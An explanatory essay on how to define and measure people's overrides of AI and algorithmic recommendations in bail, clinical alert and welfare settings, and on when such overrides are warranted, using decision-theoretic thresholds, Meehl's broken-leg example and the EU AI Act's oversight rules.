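# When people should override an AI's decision, and how to measure whether they do it well

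## What counts as an override

Computer systems now propose decisions in courts, hospitals, welfare offices and software teams. In most of these places a person may reject the proposal, and doing so is an override. Lawmakers and managers give people this power largely so that they can catch the system's mistakes. Counting overrides is therefore an obvious way to check whether the arrangement works, but the result depends a good deal on the rules for what counts as an override.

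In Virginia, pretrial officers interview defendants in jail and score them on a points-based instrument, which uses the score and the type of charge to produce a recommendation to release or detain. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024), an ethnography based on interviews with 74 people who work in the pretrial system, describes an officer who rejects some of the "release" recommendations. She gave the example of a daily heroin user with no home, job or family, who she thought would go straight back to the drug and might die of it. To reject a recommendation, an officer enters a different one in the state's case-management system and writes a short paragraph to justify it to the court, and a judge then decides whether to release the defendant.

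The instrument's "release" is a recommendation, a decision that a system proposes and a person may accept or reject. The officer's entry is an override, meaning a person's decision to replace, reverse or stop what the system recommended or was doing. If she had passed "release" on to the court, she would have adhered to the recommendation. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) treats these as the only two possible responses in yes-or-no decisions, so the shares of recommendations adhered to and overridden add up to 100%. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of opportunities to override.

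A decision can count as an override whether or not the officer was right. An override is correct if the recommendation was wrong, and wrong otherwise. The definition applies to one person at one step, so the officer overrides the instrument, and the judge may then override the officer. Another officer told Riley that being overridden by the judge was the point, because it would take the blame off pretrial staff.

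Virginia's instrument adds up points, and the hospital alerts discussed below follow fixed rules. Neither is the kind of learned model people now usually mean by AI. This difference may affect how people treat the advice, but counting overrides raises the same problems.

### Neighbours of an override

Disagreement alone is not an override. An officer who thinks a recommendation is mistaken and forwards it anyway has adhered to it.

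Delays are harder to classify. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert that appeared when a primary care physician opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure. It came with pre-ticked orders for a drug and a blood test, and the physician had to accept it, defer it or override it with a reason. The alert fired 1,243 times. Physicians overrode it 59.6% of the time and deferred it 14.6% of the time by choosing "remind me next visit". A deferral leaves the recommendation standing, so it should be counted separately. But in 650 of the 742 overrides, the physician's stated reason was a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, so most overrides were also postponements by the physicians' own account. Samal and colleagues also point out that deferring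 required no justification, so some physicians may have deferred to avoid giving a reason.

In a workaround, the person gets a different result without openly rejecting the recommendation. One Virginia officer told Riley that when a defendant is close to the line between two recommendations, the officer changes the entries for employment and drug history to see whether the recommendation changes. If it does and the officer keeps the new entries, the file shows that the officer followed the recommendation. Officers have a motive to avoid open overrides because state guidelines cap them at 15% of recommendations. Some stay under the cap by writing to the court about mitigating or aggravating circumstances instead. Riley calls all of these behaviours overrides and sorts them by how formal, traceable, visible and rule-breaking they are. For measurement, it seems better to use "override" only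 for open rejections and count workarounds separately, since a tight cap can reduce overrides by pushing people into workarounds.

Switching a system off differs from overriding it, because an override concerns a single case. Once the system is off, it makes no more recommendations from which to calculate an override rate. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, lists the power not to use a system in the same point as the power to disregard, override or reverse its output. A separate point covers interrupting a running system with a "stop" button. Stopping a system in mid-action is an override under the definition above, but it is hard to count. When a person halts a coding agent halfway through a task, there may be no single proposal to compare with what the person did, and no agreed number of moments at which the person could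 have stepped in.

### Hard cases

A workable test is to confirm that the person saw the recommendation, then compare it with what they finally did, whatever button they pressed. With the kidney alert, the button was a poor guide to what physicians did. Some pressed "override" but typed "done" or "already discussed". One wrote that the patient would start on 5 mg because of an earlier problem with potassium, but the alert's default for many patients was 5 mg of lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, so this physician may have been prescribing what the alert recommended. More often, physicians accepted the alert but did not follow it. Accepting only placed the order in a basket, and physicians signed just 33% of the basketed orders to start an ACE inhibitor.

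Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, found the same problem in a Seoul emergency department. Their earlier study, which used only logs, put the override rate for medication alerts at 61.9%. When they read the patients' records and also counted cases where a doctor withdrew an order after an alert and reissued it within 48 hours, the rate was 92.9%. The change of definition does not explain the whole gap, because they had also selected frequently overridden alerts and the hospital had changed its alert database. Still, doctors reversed many apparent acceptances within 48 hours.

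Whether a doctor who halves a dose has overridden the system depends on what the system proposed. If it recommended 10 mg and she orders 5 mg, she has adhered to the recommendation on the drug and overridden it on the dose. If it warned that her own order was too high and she halves it in response, she has adhered. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* makes a related distinction between alerts that a doctor can resolve only by replacing the drug and alerts about dose or route, which the doctor can also resolve by editing the order. The kidney alert had a menu entry for "will order different dose", which physicians chose 11 times, and each choice was recorded simply as an override.

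A user who never opens a recommendation has not overridden it, because they made no decision about it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes that the person consults the recommendation before deciding, since it is otherwise difficult to speak of reliance. Records often don't show whether the person did so. The alerts in Seoul appeared as text beside the order and required no response, so the record was the same whether a doctor read an alert and rejected it or never looked at it. CDS Hooks, from the health-data standards body HL7, is a specification for connecting advice services to patient-record software. When a user ignores a piece of advice, the software sends nothing to the service. HL7's *CDSHooksFeedback* definition allows only two reported outcomes, "accepted" and "overridden".

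### Seeing the AI's answer first or second

Researchers collect override data under two protocols. In the concurrent protocol, the person sees the case and the AI's answer together. In the sequential protocol, the person commits to an answer, sees the AI's, and then gives a final one. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used the sequential protocol. Participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction with a confidence rating, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted again.

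The extra answer allows an observer to separate two things that a concurrent record runs together. Let *d* be the share of cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and *s* the share of those cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer. If nobody who agreed at the outset then overrides, the

override rate = *d* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose a novice disagrees with the AI in 50% of cases and gives way in 80% of those, while an expert disagrees in 20% and gives way in half of those. Both have an override rate of 10%, so they look identical in a concurrent record, even though the novice gives way much more readily. A sequential record shows this difference and how good each person's unaided answers were. *A Decision Theoretic Framework* uses the quality of those unaided answers to work out how well the person and the AI could do by combining their information.

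In a sequential experiment, people give their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many workplaces nobody makes an independent decision before the AI is consulted, and that people may stick to a first answer because they have given it. Asking for a first answer also changes behaviour. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews earlier experiments in which people who answered first were less prone to follow wrong recommendations, while people who saw the AI first decided faster and felt more confident. The override rate in a sequential experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often people override an AI in a workplace where they see its recommendation first.

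### Reliance and trust

Adherence and overrides together make up reliance, which is behaviour. Trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) records reliance when the user revises an answer after seeing the AI's. The user then learns whether it was correct and rates their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing military systems, also separates the two, listing trust among a person's judgments and attitudes and reliance under performance.

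Trust surveys are cheap, but they should not replace override records. Schoeffer and colleagues explain that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews one study in which reliance rose under complexity and uncertainty while trust stayed level, and another in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it carried an AI label, yet relied on it just as much. Outside the laboratory, an officer in Virginia recommends against bail for people accused of sexual offences against children because of how a release would look, which has little to do with whether the officer trusts the score.

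Self-ratings also have problems. In *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics*, Donmez, Pina and Cummings cite an experiment in which about half the participants rated their awareness of a situation by how much information they had attended to, and the other half by how much they thought they had missed. They add that people asked at the end of a session may misremember it. Their examples concern awareness and workload, but people seem at least as likely to interpret a question about trust in different ways.

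### The choice of denominator

Suppose a system issues 200 recommendations, and the user opens 120 of them and overrides 30. The overrides are 15% of the recommendations issued and 25% of those opened. If an analyst also counts the 80 unopened recommendations as rejections, the rate rises to 55% of those issued. By the test above, the override rate is 25%, and the analyst should report the number of unopened recommendations alongside it as a separate figure.

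The choice can reverse the result of a comparison. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports counts from two Saudi hospitals between June 2015 and December 2017. The last row of the table is calculated by dividing those counts.

| | Outpatients | Inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Medications ordered | 4,251,481 | 862,829 |
| Alerts | 1,652,434 | 2,794,296 |
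| Overrides | 1,616,437 | 2,615,306 |
| Overrides per 100 alerts | 97.8 | 93.6 |
| Overrides per 100 orders | 38 | 303 |

Outpatient prescribers had slightly more overrides per alert, but inpatient prescribers had about eight times as many per order, because each inpatient order set off more than three alerts on average. Overrides per alert measure how people respond to an alert, while overrides per order measure how much of their work involves dismissing alerts.

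Override rates averaged over people also differ from those averaged over alerts. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney-related alerts. The 544 prescribers who triggered 20 or fewer alerts had an average override rate of 70%. The other 40 triggered almost half of all the alerts and overrode 90.5% of theirs, so a few heavy users raised the overall rate substantially.

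### What an override log must hold

Most of the problems so far come from records that somebody designed for another purpose. A log that can support the measurements needs at least these entries:

- The recommendation in full, with the inputs behind it and any later edits to them. Without the edits, an officer's adjustment of a drug history is invisible.
- The version of the AI system. The Seoul hospital's change of database is one reason its two override rates are hard to compare.
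- What the person saw, including whether they opened the recommendation and whether it came with an explanation or a confidence figure.
- The final action, linked to the recommendation, with a fixed closing date so that reissued orders and repeated deferrals end up in the right place.
- The time taken. HL7's format requires the moment of the response; a log also needs the moment of display, or nobody can tell a considered rejection from a reflex.
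- The reason, preferably from a short menu with room for free text. HL7 leaves it optional. The typed comments on the kidney alert are what revealed the overrides that were really agreements.
- The later outcome, or a note that the decision itself made the outcome unobservable.

### The objection that reliance is not a yes-or-no choice

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that accept-or-reject measures fit clinical work badly. A clinician may follow only part of a recommendation, depending on how urgent the case is, or may take an idea from it and do something else. Even a wrong AI diagnosis might prompt a useful test, but a study that scores only agreement with the diagnosis would record that as the AI misleading the doctor.

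The evidence largely supports them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions with AI teammates, only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses, and people who departed from the AIs often still built their revised answers from AI-provided content. In Virginia, an officer followed the recommendation to release a first-time defendant charged with arson but added a supervision plan. The clearest evidence comes from the trial of the kidney alert. Physicians who saw the alert placed and signed orders in line with its advice 49.9% of the time, compared with 34.6% when the alert was triggered but not shown. Those who saw it overrode it most of the time, but it still appears to have changed their prescribing, partly through orders they placed elsewhere in the software.

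Sivaraman and colleagues want to make reliance measures more realistic, not abandon them. Researchers could measure partial overrides, but they would need to break the recommendation into parts (drug, dose, timing, follow-up) and record the final action for each. HL7's standard offers limited support for this. A user can accept some of the suggestions on a card, but the outcome is then recorded as "accepted", and the suggestions the user did not accept are not marked separately.

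For quantities, the measure would also need the person's first intention. Research on advice-taking uses a ratio called the weight of advice, which is the distance from the first answer to the final one divided by the distance from the first answer to the recommendation. In the earlier example, the doctor orders 5 mg when the system recommends 10. If she first meant to prescribe nothing, she moved halfway towards the advice and the ratio is 0.5. If she meant to prescribe 5 mg all along, she ignored the advice and the ratio is 0. The ratio is undefined when the first intention already matches the recommendation, and it can't be calculated from a concurrent record, which doesn't include the first intention. Somebody with clinical knowledge must also decide in advance how large a departure matters for each drug, because a 5 mg difference can be trivial for one and dangerous for another.

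## When an override is warranted

A good log records what the AI recommended, what the person did and often what happened next. People with all this information can still disagree about whether the override was a good decision, because they may be judging it by its outcome, by what the person knew, or by what the person had authority to decide.

### Outcome, knowledge and authority

Suppose a council uses an AI system to decide each evening whether to salt its roads, and tonight it recommends against it. Ann, who runs the northern depot, overrides it because she thinks Tuesdays are unlucky. The northern roads freeze. Ben, who runs the southern depot, overrides it because the temperature sensor that feeds the system failed at noon and a driver has just reported ice on a bridge. In the south, a warm front arrives early, the roads stay wet and the salt is wasted.

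Ann's override turned out to be correct and Ben's turned out to be wrong, but only Ben had good grounds for overriding, given what each of them knew. He had strong evidence that the system was mistaken, and he will prevent accidents if he keeps acting on evidence like that. Ann made a lucky guess, and she will waste a lot of salt if she keeps overriding on Tuesdays.

Overrides based on good evidence are correct more often than guesses, so an analyst with thousands of cases can learn a lot from outcomes alone. The outcome of a single case is weak evidence of whether the override was warranted. A manager who reprimands Ben for the wasted salt will teach him to ignore failed sensors.

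Authority matters when the person and the AI are pursuing different goals. Carla, at a third depot, accepts the forecast but salts one road anyway because it leads to a dialysis clinic. The system weighs the cost of salt against the expected number of accidents, but does not count patients who miss treatment. If the council has told its supervisors to protect access to clinics, Carla has the authority to apply that goal. If she salts her own street out of affection for her neighbours, she is also applying a goal that the system leaves out, but nobody has authorised her to.

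An override is warranted if it passes the tests of knowledge and authority, whatever happens afterwards. The Virginia officer who overrode a "release" recommendation because she feared for a heroin user's life may have lacked the authority to do so, even if her fear was well founded. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, gives the legal objective of bail as setting the lowest bail that will ensure court appearance and public safety. This objective does not include the defendant's own survival. If her fear was well founded, the override was warranted only if Virginia's rules also let officers weigh a defendant's own safety, which re-arrest data cannot show.

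### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of an override based on private information. A formula predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the man has just broken his leg. The observer should reject the prediction, even if the formula is usually more accurate than the observer.

A formula that predicts whether someone will go out for the evening is unlikely to include broken legs, because few people in its data will have had one. A person can work out the effect of a broken leg without such data. The case for overriding the formula is persuasive because the fact is certain, the formula lacks it, and it nearly settles the matter by itself. Few of the facts that people cite when they override a recommendation meet all three conditions.

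Meehl's 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical methods. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reports his count, in which the statistical method did about as well as the clinician or better in all but one of 16 to 20 studies. By his 1996 preface, the count had reached 136 studies, and people's informal predictions were more accurate in no more than 5% of them.

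This line of research's reply to the broken-leg case is that people often mistake ordinary facts for decisive exceptions. They lose more accuracy by abandoning the formula when it is right than they gain by correcting its mistakes.

In one study in Meehl's book, fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of new college students after interviewing each student for 45 minutes to an hour. Between them they saw 543 students. They had the two numbers the formula used (an aptitude test score and high-school rank), plus several other tests. Eleven counsellors were less accurate than the formula, and the other three were more accurate by margins too small to be statistically significant. Even when counsellors knew the formula's prediction before making their own, they tended to be less accurate than the formula, so departing from it did more harm than good, though this result was only borderline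 significant. Seeing the formula's prediction did help the weakest counsellors, who then predicted as well as the good ones.

In another study, skilled readers of case files rated specific features of initial interviews, and a crude formula that combined their ratings predicted the eventual outcome fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52 in 47 new cases. When the same readers predicted the outcome directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity. They evidently had trouble weighing the features that mattered, even though they could notice them. This suggests asking people who want to override an AI to report the fact it lacks, and using a rule to decide how much that fact should count.

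Most of these comparisons score people and formulas on every case, so they don't isolate overrides. A clinician could do worse than the formula overall and still be right to override it in the few cases where a patient has the equivalent of a broken leg. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* examines actual overrides in bail decisions and reports that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Meehl also warned that a clinician who beats the formula in one study may just have been the luckiest of a mediocre group, which is a reason to be slow to give anyone extra freedom to override based on a short record.

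### How strong the evidence must be

For a yes-or-no decision, we can calculate exactly how much a fact should count. Let p be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, given everything the person knows. Let L_f be the loss from following a wrong recommendation and L_o the loss from overriding a right one, each compared with deciding correctly.

Following the recommendation does harm only if it is wrong, so the expected loss is p × L_f. Overriding does harm only if the recommendation is right, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × L_o. The person should override when following has the higher expected loss:

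p × L_f > (1 − p) × L_o

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > L_o / (L_o + L_f)

When wrongly overriding and wrongly accepting a recommendation are equally bad, the person should override if the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If leaving an icy road unsalted is nine times as bad as wasting salt, the person should override a recommendation not to salt when the chance that it is wrong is above one in ten.

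People rarely know p directly. They may know roughly how often the AI is right, and they have noticed a cue that makes them doubt it this time. Bayes' rule combines the two. The odds that the recommendation is wrong equal the odds before the cue, multiplied by the ratio of the cue's probability when the AI is wrong to its probability when the AI is right. An AI that is right 90% of the time starts with odds of 1 to 9 of being wrong. With equal losses, the person should override once those odds pass 1 to 1, so the cue must be more than 9 times as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the odds start at 4 to 6, and the cue need only be more than 1.5 times as likely.

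In general, for an AI with accuracy *a*, the cue must be more than [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × [L_o / L_f] times likelier when the AI is wrong:

| Accuracy of the AI | Equal losses | L_f nine times L_o |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 11 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.17 |

If an AI is right 90% of the time, and wrongly following it causes nine times the loss of wrongly overriding it, following and overriding are equally good before the person has any evidence about the case at hand. Any cue that points towards an error is then enough to justify an override. If the AI is right only 60% of the time and the losses are the same, the person should override unless there is good evidence that the AI is right. Nobody should leave a system in that state, since its operator could change its default recommendation.

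Meehl's case passes the test easily. Suppose the formula is right 90% of the time and broken legs are a hundred times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go to the cinema. Learning of the broken leg moves the odds of an error from 1:9 to 100:9, a probability of 92%. If the observer had noticed only that the man looked tired, and tiredness is twice as common among people who stay at home, the probability of an error would rise from 10% to just 18%. The observer should then still follow the formula, even though tiredness is real evidence that the formula lacks. People who see too many broken legs may often be making this mistake of finding a relevant fact without asking whether it is strong enough.

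The calculation goes wrong if the person uses evidence that the AI has already taken into account. A judge who doubts a "release" recommendation because of a long criminal record has learned little if the record went into the score. Overlapping cues cause the same problem. Four independent cues, each twice as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right, together multiply the odds of an error by 16, but four signs of the same fact may raise the odds little more than one would.

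The accuracy figure also has to be specific to the type of recommendation. A bail algorithm could be right 90% of the time overall, but 97% of the time when it recommends release and only 70% of the time when it recommends detention. Suppose wrongly accepting a recommendation is as bad as wrongly rejecting it. To reject a "release" recommendation, a judge would then need a cue that is more than 32 times as likely to appear when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. To reject a "detain" recommendation, the cue would need to be only about 2.3 times as likely.

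Often the person can check before deciding, as Ben could by sending a driver to look at the road. A check that costs *c* and always reveals the truth is worth making when *c* is less than both p × L_f and (1 − p) × L_o, because without it the person would choose the option with the lower of these two losses. With losses of £100 either way, a check is worth up to £10 if there is a 10% chance that the AI is wrong, and up to £50 if there is a 50% chance. If an icy road would cost £900 and wasted salt £100, even a 10% chance of error justifies spending up to £90. Checks are worth most near the threshold, and a check that could not change the decision is worth nothing.

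Overriding can also take work, such as writing the paragraph that Virginia's pretrial officers give the court. If that work costs *k*, the threshold rises to (L_o + *k*) / (L_o + L_f). When both losses are £100 and the paperwork costs £10, a person facing a 90% accurate AI needs a cue that is 11 times as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right, instead of 9 times. The paperwork will deter some guesses, but also a few overrides that would have been worth making without it.

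### When the AI predicts the wrong thing

All of this assumes that people agree on what makes a recommendation wrong, but Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) argue in *Under-reliance or misalignment?* that they often don't. AI systems usually predict a proxy, a recorded outcome that stands in for what decision-makers care about. Lenders' systems predict default as a proxy for creditworthiness, but a natural disaster can make a careful borrower default. Bail algorithms predict re-arrest, but police sometimes arrest innocent people and miss guilty ones.

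One example is a tool that helps social workers in Allegheny County screen reports of child abuse and neglect. It predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, but social workers have said that they override it partly because they are looking for immediate danger to the child. Suppose the tool gives a child a low score, a worker who believes the child is in danger this week opens an investigation, and the child never enters foster care. An analyst who scores the decision against placement records will count the override as wrong, even though the worker may have been right about the danger. If many workers make overrides like this, the analyst will report that they under-rely on the tool.

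The investigation may also have removed the danger, for instance by connecting the family with help. Guerdan and colleagues note that past interventions distort the tool as well as the scoring. In the old records, families who received help look like families who never needed it, so a model fitted to those records gives similar families low scores. If a worker then does nothing because the score is low, the family misses the help that the earlier families received.

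A poor proxy can also make people's decisions look better than they were. If the tool and the worker both flag a child who was in no danger, and the child is later placed in care, the records will show appropriate reliance. Sometimes the proxy picks up real abuse that workers miss, in which case they ought to rely on the tool more. So when the proxy doesn't match the real goal, we can't use the usual score to judge whether the people are right.

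Guerdan and colleagues want evaluators to distinguish a bad prediction from a bad target. The man with the broken leg is an example of a bad prediction, since everybody agrees that the question is whether he will go to the cinema. Allegheny's workers object to the target, so telling them how accurately the tool predicts foster care will not answer their objection. An organisation that misses this difference may press its staff to follow a tool that predicts the wrong thing.

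Algorithms rate young defendants as high-risk because young people are more often re-arrested, and judges sometimes release them anyway because they see youth as reducing culpability. Guerdan and colleagues treat this as another example of a gap between re-arrest and the judge's broader notion of "risk to society". But how much a defendant is to blame is a different matter from how dangerous the defendant is, so a better measure of danger would not resolve the disagreement. Whether the override is warranted depends on whether the judge has the authority to consider culpability. Culpability is a normal consideration at sentencing, but it is much less clear that a judge may use it at a bail hearing if the only aims are court appearance and public safety.

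### The objection that values can excuse any override

If people may override an AI because it leaves out a legitimate goal, they can defend almost any override. A judge who releases a friend's son can cite compassion, and a social worker who dislikes the software can say it doesn't measure real safety. The idea of a warranted override is useful only if some results could count against an override.

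The best protection is for an organisation to list in advance the goals its staff may apply, and to require each person to give the reason for an override when making it, before anyone knows the outcome. An auditor can then check whether the stated fact was true, whether the goal was on the list, and whether the person applied it consistently. If Carla salts the road to the clinic but leaves an identical road to another clinic untreated, access to treatment was probably not her reason. If someone claims that the proxy is at fault, the auditor can use another measure of the same goal. For Allegheny's workers, that might be later hospital treatment for injuries among the children whose low scores they rejected.

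Reasons for an override have to be specific enough to check. In Kentucky, a judge who wanted to override a recommendation for lenient bail only had to say a few words to a pretrial officer on the telephone, and Albright gives "flight risk" as an example. The state's risk score already predicted failure to appear in court, so an auditor can't tell whether a judge who said "flight risk" had heard something the score omits or simply disagreed with the score. An auditor could check a reason such as "has a one-way ticket for Friday."

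Audits will not catch every dishonest override. People learn which reasons pass, and an auditor looking at a single case can't tell an honest reason from a plausible false one. Patterns across many cases are harder to fake. Staff also need a way to propose good reasons that nobody thought to list, or the list will become another incomplete objective. So the objection holds for values that people come up with after the event, but it is much weaker against values that they declared beforehand and apply consistently.

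### How blame moves the threshold

The rule uses the losses to everyone affected by the decision. The person deciding may instead weigh the losses to their own career or reputation. If following a recommendation protects them from blame, they lose less from following a wrong one than everyone else does. Suppose the real losses are equal, but people who follow a wrong recommendation receive only a quarter of the blame they would get for overriding a right one. Their personal threshold for overriding is then an 80% chance that the AI is wrong, instead of 50%. If the AI is 90% accurate, they will wait for a cue that is 36 times as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right, although 9 times would be enough.

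Albright builds a model of bail on this idea. A judge who sets lenient bail (no money required) faces criticism if the defendant then commits a crime or fails to appear. A judge who sets money bail and keeps the defendant in jail makes no visible mistake, because nobody can see what the defendant would have done. If the state recommends leniency, the judge can point to the recommendation when a lenient decision goes badly. The model therefore predicts more lenient decisions, even if the judge learns nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation.

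By 2011, pretrial officers in Kentucky were using a points-based score to sort defendants into low, moderate and high risk, and could tell judges the result. A new law that June introduced a recommendation of lenient bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but didn't change how the score was calculated. Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change, using high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as the control group. Lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%.

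Part of that rise could have come from the score, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk. A simpler check is to look at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see without a label that they were low-risk, yet lenient bail for them also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

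This is strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason. Judges may have deferred to the legislature's view of how lenient bail should be, or disliked having to give even a brief reason for an override. Albright says only that the results are consistent with lower liability, and supports that reading with anecdotes. Judges in New York routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal after a defendant released on low bail, contrary to the risk assessment, went on to kill. As noted earlier, one officer in Virginia welcomed being overridden by the judge for a similar reason.

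The rise in lenient bail also doesn't show whether Kentucky's judges moved toward or away from the right threshold. If fear of criticism had made them too harsh before, the legislature may have brought them closer to the right threshold by shielding them from that criticism. The figures imply that judges still often overrode the recommendation, setting money bail for around half of the defendants for whom the state recommended leniency.

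*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges under pressure from competitive partisan elections. The data covered 38,953 hearings before 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017. The algorithm recommended detention in a fifth of cases, and judges released 67% of those defendants. They overrode only 12% of the recommendations to release.

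Just before an election, judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain, then soon returned to normal. Angelova and colleagues found that these judges' cases closely resembled those of other judges, with the same share of detention recommendations and similar criminal histories. It is hard to think of anything the judges could have learned about defendants that would matter only around the election. The election had made visible mistakes riskier for them. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detentions did little for public safety. Only 17 judges faced voters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other courts, but it is evidence against the hope that public scrutiny alone makes people override more wisely.

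### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives people the power to override "high-risk" AI systems but does not specify when they should use it. The category includes many systems used in hiring, credit, policing and the courts. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to reject an output or decide not to use the system in any particular situation. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate to the case.

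Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not set a threshold of evidence for an override, list the goals an overseer may apply, or establish who is to blame if an override turns out badly. Article 26 partly addresses authority by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 limits what people may do with a result only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. In most such uses, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

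An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's report *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as those in hiring or policing, must now comply from 2 December 2027. AI built into products that EU safety law already covers must comply from 2 August 2028.

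## Scoring overrides when the right answer is known

The EU AI Act will require many organisations to have people who can reject an AI's output, but the organisations may not know whether those people reject the right outputs. The easiest way to find out is to test the reviewers on cases that are already settled, such as old X-rays with confirmed diagnoses or exam scripts marked by senior examiners. Each override is then either correct or wrong, and scoring is mostly counting how many are correct.

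### The four cells

In a yes-or-no task, the AI's recommendation is either right or wrong, and the person either follows or overrides it, so every decision falls into one of four cases.

| | Recommendation correct | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person adheres | Correct adherence (final decision right) | Wrong adherence (final decision wrong) |
| Person overrides | Wrong override (final decision wrong) | Correct override (final decision right) |

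Schoeffer and colleagues express each cell as a share of all cases, so the four shares add up to 100%. The AI was right in both cells of the left-hand column:

AI accuracy = correct adherence + wrong overrides

The team's final decision is right when the person follows a correct recommendation or rejects a wrong one:

team accuracy = correct adherence + correct overrides

Correct adherence appears in both lines, so it drops out when we subtract one from the other:

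team accuracy − AI accuracy = correct overrides − wrong overrides

A person who never overrides the AI leaves its accuracy unchanged. Each correct override adds one right decision and each wrong override removes one, so the person improves on the AI only if more than half of their overrides are correct. This is hard when the AI is accurate. If it is right 95% of the time, someone who overrode recommendations at random would be correct in only one override out of 20.

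In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI advises on ten decisions and gets seven right, and the person overrides three recommendations. The team's accuracy depends on which three:

| Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 60% |
| 0 | 3 | 40% |

The override rate is 30% in every row, the same as the AI's error rate. Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as following a larger share of recommendations than the AI gets right, and under-reliance as following a smaller share, so by their definition nobody in the table over-relies or under-relies. But the person in the bottom row followed all three wrong recommendations and rejected three correct ones. Applying the terms to individual decisions seems to describe that row much better, since it gives three cases of over-reliance and three of under-reliance.

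Somebody who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones would average 58% in this example, 12 points below the AI. But with only ten cases, that person would still have an 18% chance of beating the AI, because 22 of the 120 ways to choose three recommendations out of ten include at least two of the three wrong ones. The chance can still be high in a larger test. With 100 cases, an AI that is 60% accurate and five blind overrides, it is about 31%. Evaluators should therefore be slow to infer skill when the team beats the AI by only a case or two.

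### Working backwards from totals

Many experiments report only the override rate and the two accuracy figures. In a yes-or-no task, that is enough to fill in the table. Correct and wrong overrides add up to the override rate, and the difference between them is the team's gain over the AI, so

correct overrides = (override rate + gain) / 2

and wrong overrides are whatever remains. Schoeffer and colleagues used this method on earlier experiments. In one, people saw fixed explanations from an AI that was 67.4% accurate. They overrode 14.1% of its recommendations and finished 5.9 points below it, which means that 4.1% of all cases were correct overrides and 10.0% were wrong ones. In the baseline condition of another, people overrode 40.4% of the recommendations from an AI that was 57.1% accurate. Correct overrides made up 21.4% of cases and wrong ones 19.0%, for a gain of 2.4 points. The people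 who overrode nearly three times as often did better relative to their AI, partly because a weaker AI leaves more errors to catch.

The same arithmetic can show how two interventions differ even when they improve accuracy equally. Suppose people override half the recommendations of a 70% accurate AI, more or less at random, and get 50% of decisions right. Two kinds of explanation each raise their accuracy to 60%. With the first, people override 70% of recommendations, catching every error the AI makes but also rejecting 40 correct recommendations in every 100 cases. With the second, they override only 10%, and every override is wrong, so accuracy rises only because people have mostly stopped overriding. A designer who looked at accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer either explanation, even though only the first group showed any sign of recognising the AI's errors.

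### The ceiling on useful overrides

An AI that is right 90% of the time makes errors in 10% of cases, so correct overrides can't exceed 10% of cases. If a person overrides 25% of recommendations, at least 15% of cases must be wrong overrides, and the team must end up at least five points less accurate than the AI. In general, let *e* be the AI's error rate and *O* the override rate. When *O* is larger than *e*, the best possible result is to correct all the errors and waste the remaining overrides:

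largest possible gain = *e* − (*O* − *e*) = 2*e* − *O*

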